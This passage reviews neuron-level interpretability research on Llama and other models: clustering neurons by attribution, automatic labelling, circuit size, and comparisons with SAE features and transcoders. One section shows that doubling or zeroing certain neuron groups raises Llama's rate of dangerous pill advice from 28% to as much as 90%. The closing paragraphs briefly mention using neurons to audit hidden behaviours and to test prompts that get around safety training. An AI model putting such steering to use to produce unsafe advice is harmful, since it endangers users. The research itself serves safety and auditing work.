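$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

If two neurons respond to the same tokens (a = 0.9) but have different effects (c = 0.1), their similarity is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The low score matters for steering, because a group of neurons that have opposite effects has little effect overall. ADAG averages the similarities over the prompts in which both neurons appear, and a standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into the number of groups the researcher chooses.

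Arora and colleagues tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under simpler methods. But the groups were not clearly separated, scoring 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

Each group then gets two descriptions, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. ADAG reuses the explainer and simulator that Transluce released in 2024 for the inputs, but the brackets now mark the most influential tokens instead of the most active ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, serves as both explainer and simulator for the outputs. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the best description of each kind into a short label such as "Dallas Texas".

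### How good the labels are

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas question. The expert saw the same information as the explainers, and the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions.

| Description of | Human mean score | Machine mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

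For inputs, the machine scored higher on four groups and the expert on the other four. For outputs, the machine scored higher on seven and tied on one. Arora and colleagues call its output descriptions vastly better, but the machine's score for each group is the best of 20 attempts, according to the table's caption. They also report that going from 5 attempts to 20 raised input scores substantially. The same model wrote the output descriptions and simulated from them, which may have favoured its own wording. The automatic descriptions are usable here, but eight groups from one circuit are weak evidence that they are better than an expert's.

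High scores are also easier to get than in 2024, because ADAG scores a description on the same prompts that the explainer used to write it. A description that lists the cities in those prompts can therefore score highly.

Some input descriptions are bad. One begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader", and another gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location. This may be partly because Transluce trained the explainer on tokens where a neuron is active, whereas ADAG gives it tokens that made the neuron active. Condensing the descriptions hides such faults but doesn't necessarily fix them. The same numbered group appears as "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's lists and as "state tokens" in another.

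Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, show that a label can score highly and still be uninformative. They used GPT-5 mini to describe and group learned features in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. On addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 group labels named a step in the arithmetic. Most named surface details such as a particular digit. Yet a language model given a group's description could pick out the group's member from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

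Patel and colleagues also used ADAG's code to trace neurons in Gemma on 100 questions about capitals. Their method assigned only 21.6% of the neurons to groups, compared with 60.2% of the learned features. The neuron lists were about three times as long, so they probably included more units of little importance. The method grouped a similar number of units per question (32 neurons and 27 features).

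### Steering with ADAG's groups

ADAG's most practical test used a prompt that can lead Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of having received "ridiculous advice", has five pills left over from breakfast, can't remember which to take next and is in a hurry. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them, sampling 50 replies to the original prompt each time. Without these changes, 28% of the replies were harmful.

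| Group's label | Harmful replies, group zeroed | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave much as Arora and colleagues' account predicts. The "safety redirect" group responds to the word "pills". Zeroing its 13 neurons made harmful advice three times as common, although it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The other group responds to the word "ridiculous", and doubling its activations also made most replies harmful. Across the 150 variants, the number of harmful replies correlated negatively with attribution to the "safety redirect" group and positively with attribution to the "ridiculous" group.

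The last two labels are misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group should have made Llama less careful, but it eliminated the harmful replies, while removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. ADAG can therefore find groups of neurons that strongly affect a behaviour, but a user has to steer a group to learn whether it increases or reduces that behaviour, because the label may suggest the opposite.

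### Why a neuron is active may lie far back in the text

Arora and colleagues also used attribution profiles to examine how far back in a text the causes of a neuron's activation lie. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama, found the 20 web excerpts that most strongly activated each polarity, and computed how much each earlier token contributed. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the influence came from further back.

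This is a problem for descriptions based on where a neuron is active. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "he" because a pope was mentioned 40 tokens earlier. Attribution would highlight the mention of the pope, but an exemplar in Transluce's format puts brackets only around "he", so the explainer may miss the connection and write "masculine pronouns".

The 2024 descriptions still have some value despite this finding. Choi and colleagues gave the explainer excerpts of up to 65 tokens, so it could see a cause 40 tokens back, but nothing from before the excerpt. A description can also predict where a neuron is active without identifying the cause, and the simulation score measures only the prediction. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Arora and colleagues left out the marker that opens every text, which received most of the attribution in later layers, and their excerpts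 stopped at 128 tokens.

A neuron's effects can also appear later in the text. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to Llama's next token was at an earlier position than the one from which Llama made the prediction. A description based on the words a neuron promotes immediately after it is active would miss these effects.

### Availability

The code for Monitor and the description pipeline is still public in Transluce's *observatory* (2024), under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. People can therefore run their own copy without relying on Transluce's website, but they need access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. As of August 2026, Transluce had last updated this code on 16 March and ADAG's on 11 April, though it had updated other projects in July.

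Transluce also still offered its 2024 explainer and simulator on Hugging Face in July 2026, unchanged since 31 October 2024. They work with models that split text into tokens as Llama 3 does. Arora and colleagues had no fine-tuned explainer or simulator for Qwen3 32B, a newer model from Alibaba, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 when they ran ADAG on it.

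## Neurons or SAE features as the unit of analysis

In October 2024, Transluce gave practical reasons for working with neurons. Neurons were the simplest unit to try, they already worked well in Monitor, and they come with the model, so nobody has to train an SAE first. Transluce did not say that neurons were better than SAE features, but it thought even neurons that mix meanings might be useful. For example, "Bible" neurons that activate on unrelated text, such as a question about decimals, might show where superposition causes a model's errors.

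That same month, however, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons. They judged a description by whether a language model could use it to tell texts that activate a unit from texts that don't. In a stricter version, the model had to decide whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the unit. SAE features did better even when Paulo and colleagues kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero.

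### Why neuron circuits looked large

Besides units that are easy to describe, researchers tracing a circuit want a few units to account for a behaviour. Neurons had seemed to do badly at this too, but in January 2026 Arora and colleagues argued that earlier studies had measured the wrong numbers and ranked them with a noisy method.

Earlier comparisons wrongly used the MLP's outputs in place of its neurons' activations. For each token, an MLP in Llama computes 14,336 activations, and a matrix called the down projection turns them into the 4,096 outputs that the MLP adds to the residual stream. A single neuron generally adds something to every output, so a circuit made of outputs may need thousands of them to capture what one neuron does. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations also work better because the gate acts on each one separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual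 activations, while nothing comparable happens to the outputs.

The noisy method was integrated gradients. It averages a derivative at several points between a neuron's activation on one prompt and its activation on a contrasting prompt. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for this. They replaced it with RelP, which another group developed at the same time and which needs only one:

1. Run the model normally and store the activations.
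2. Freeze three things at the values they had in that run: the attention weights, the divisor that normalises the residual stream, and the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) inside SiLU.
3. Work backwards from the output to get each neuron's derivative, halving it at every multiplication inside a gated neuron.
4. Multiply the derivative by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts.

The halving corrects a double count. Suppose a neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6. The derivative with respect to the 3 is 2, so the 3's contribution is 3 times 2, or 6. The 2's contribution is also 6 by the same calculation, which makes the total 12. Halving both contributions brings the total back to 6. The frozen quantities make the backward pass an approximation, but Arora and colleagues used RelP only to rank the neurons, then tested the chosen ones in the original model.

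### The subject-verb agreement test

The test used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which Llama should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. Two measures then describe a circuit C:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

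Here m(M) is the value of m in the unaltered model, and m(∅) is its value when the researchers fix every candidate unit at its average activation. For m(C) they fix only the units outside the circuit, and for m(C̄) only those inside it. If m(M) = 5, m(∅) = 1, m(C) = 4.8 and m(C̄) = 1.2, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95 and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

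Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of prompts per template to find the circuit and another 40 to test it. The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection. Even with integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

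That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 2.3 million candidates in a five-word opening, where Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token. The main result also held when they found circuits without contrasting prompts. In two Gemma 2 models, activations again gave far smaller circuits than outputs and came close to the SAEs.

The design of the test helps keep the circuits small. Units fixed at their average can still carry whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons account only for the choice between singular and plural, which is a small part of processing the sentence. Other behaviours may not reduce to a choice between two words in a fixed template.

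The connections between neurons also far outnumber the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is the problem ADAG addresses.

### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used learned features to trace these steps in another model, so Arora and colleagues had a result to compare theirs with.

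RelP found 257 neurons with high attribution. Using Transluce's 2024 descriptions, the researchers picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories in Anthropic's study. Some neurons fit their groups loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron mainly to words ending in "un".

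Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed Llama's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states. The researchers also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079, on 50 similar questions. Its negative activations are described as the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation alone made Llama's top answer the state instead of its capital on most of the questions. These results are good evidence that Llama works out the state on the way to the answer, and that a single neuron can strongly affect one step.

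The six groups are weaker evidence. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so we can infer little about the other 234 from the match with Anthropic's categories. The researchers also removed 12 neurons from the case-study circuits by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons may still contribute to the answer, but a description of the texts that activate them would not explain how.

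A small circuit covers only what its neurons do on one task, so it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. Arora and colleagues' work on addition shows how much looking at one task can leave out. They gave Llama 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron on how well its attribution separated one last digit from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

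| Neuron and polarity | Last digit of the sum | Separation | Transluce's 2024 description |
|---|---|---|---|
| L28/N10436, negative | 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 and 1797, in texts on US presidents or history |
| L21/N10677, negative | 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |

The years in the first description end in 7, which is a clue, but someone searching the database for arithmetic would probably not find either neuron. The neurons were good units for tracing this computation, even though their descriptions were little help in identifying it.

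### What learned features can add

Arora and colleagues also object to SAEs themselves. An SAE rebuilds a model's activations imperfectly, and the part it misses has no description. A test of circuits must still account for that part, so the agreement test included it in the SAE circuits as an extra "error" unit. An SAE can also split one concept into several narrower features, and a general feature can fail to activate on a case it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. Training an SAE also costs money, and anyone who wants to follow a model through its own training may need to train SAEs repeatedly.

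The best reply is that learned features capture some things that single neurons do not. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides evidence for this, although it mostly favours neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a whole MLP's output from its input through a few active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. Transcoder features were active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and neurons almost never were.

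In another example, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. The transcoder's features each combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red. Researchers developed learned features to deal with polysemantic neurons like these.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also help explain why Paulo and colleagues found neurons so much harder to interpret. On the strongest activations, a judge could tell one neuron's texts from another's about as well as it could for transcoder features, but it did worse on neurons than on features when the sample included weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues drew examples from across the range of activation strengths, while Transluce used only the strongest, so the two groups were partly measuring different things.

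However, many transcoder features are near copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to in the residual stream closely match those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, neuron features accounted for 59% and 65% of all feature activations in two public transcoders. They were much rarer in early layers.

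The near copies were also the more reliable features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, usually most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer it imitated if each neuron's two polarities are counted separately (10,240 neurons in all). A feature that depends on the random start may reflect the transcoder more than the model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the phrase and colour features.

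They also tried replacing each MLP with only its most active neurons. With a trained linear correction for the neurons' combined output, the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders. Without the correction the neurons did badly, so they also needed some training in this test. Transcoders still rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately. In circuits of practical size, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also accounted for more of the computation than neurons did, though another common type of transcoder did not.

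### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, measured sparsity across ordinary text instead of on one task. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and through one shared expert that processes every token.

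The 92.2% applies only to the experts chosen for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When its neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together, which is fairer, reduced the share needed to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% suggests.

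inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
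| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Granite model is about the size of the Llama model in which Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons for a circuit. Their figure is compatible with inneratom-ai's, because a circuit covers one narrow behaviour, while inneratom-ai's test covers everything a model does to predict ordinary text. Neurons may therefore work well for investigating a particular behaviour but still leave far too much to read for anyone who wants to explain a whole model. No one can say that learned features do better until a transcoder passes the same test.

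### Whether neurons have one meaning

Sparsity alone does not make a neuron interpretable, since a model could rely on a few neurons that each mean many things. Tigges and colleagues therefore grouped each neuron's activations by function, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used the result. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. In a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B, their co-author Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron polarities have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

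Cammarata argues that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron's meaning broadening during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Counting that as one job is reasonable, but it shows how much the 90% figure depends on judgement. Cammarata says the figure changes with what counts as one thing and with the number of weak activations included.

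The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for nonsense, for patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, and for prompts designed to get around its safety training. Interpretability is meant to help with unexpected behaviour, so success on familiar text is not enough. The same concern applies to Transluce's descriptions, which are based on text from web pages and ordinary chats.

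At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also revisited the other two reasons researchers had for no longer analysing neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

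Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons in safety work. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering result is more encouraging than that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose best descriptions matched the effects of no more than half of MLP neurons. But Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons for the task, using both the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons can contain a few that steer a given behaviour well even if most do not.
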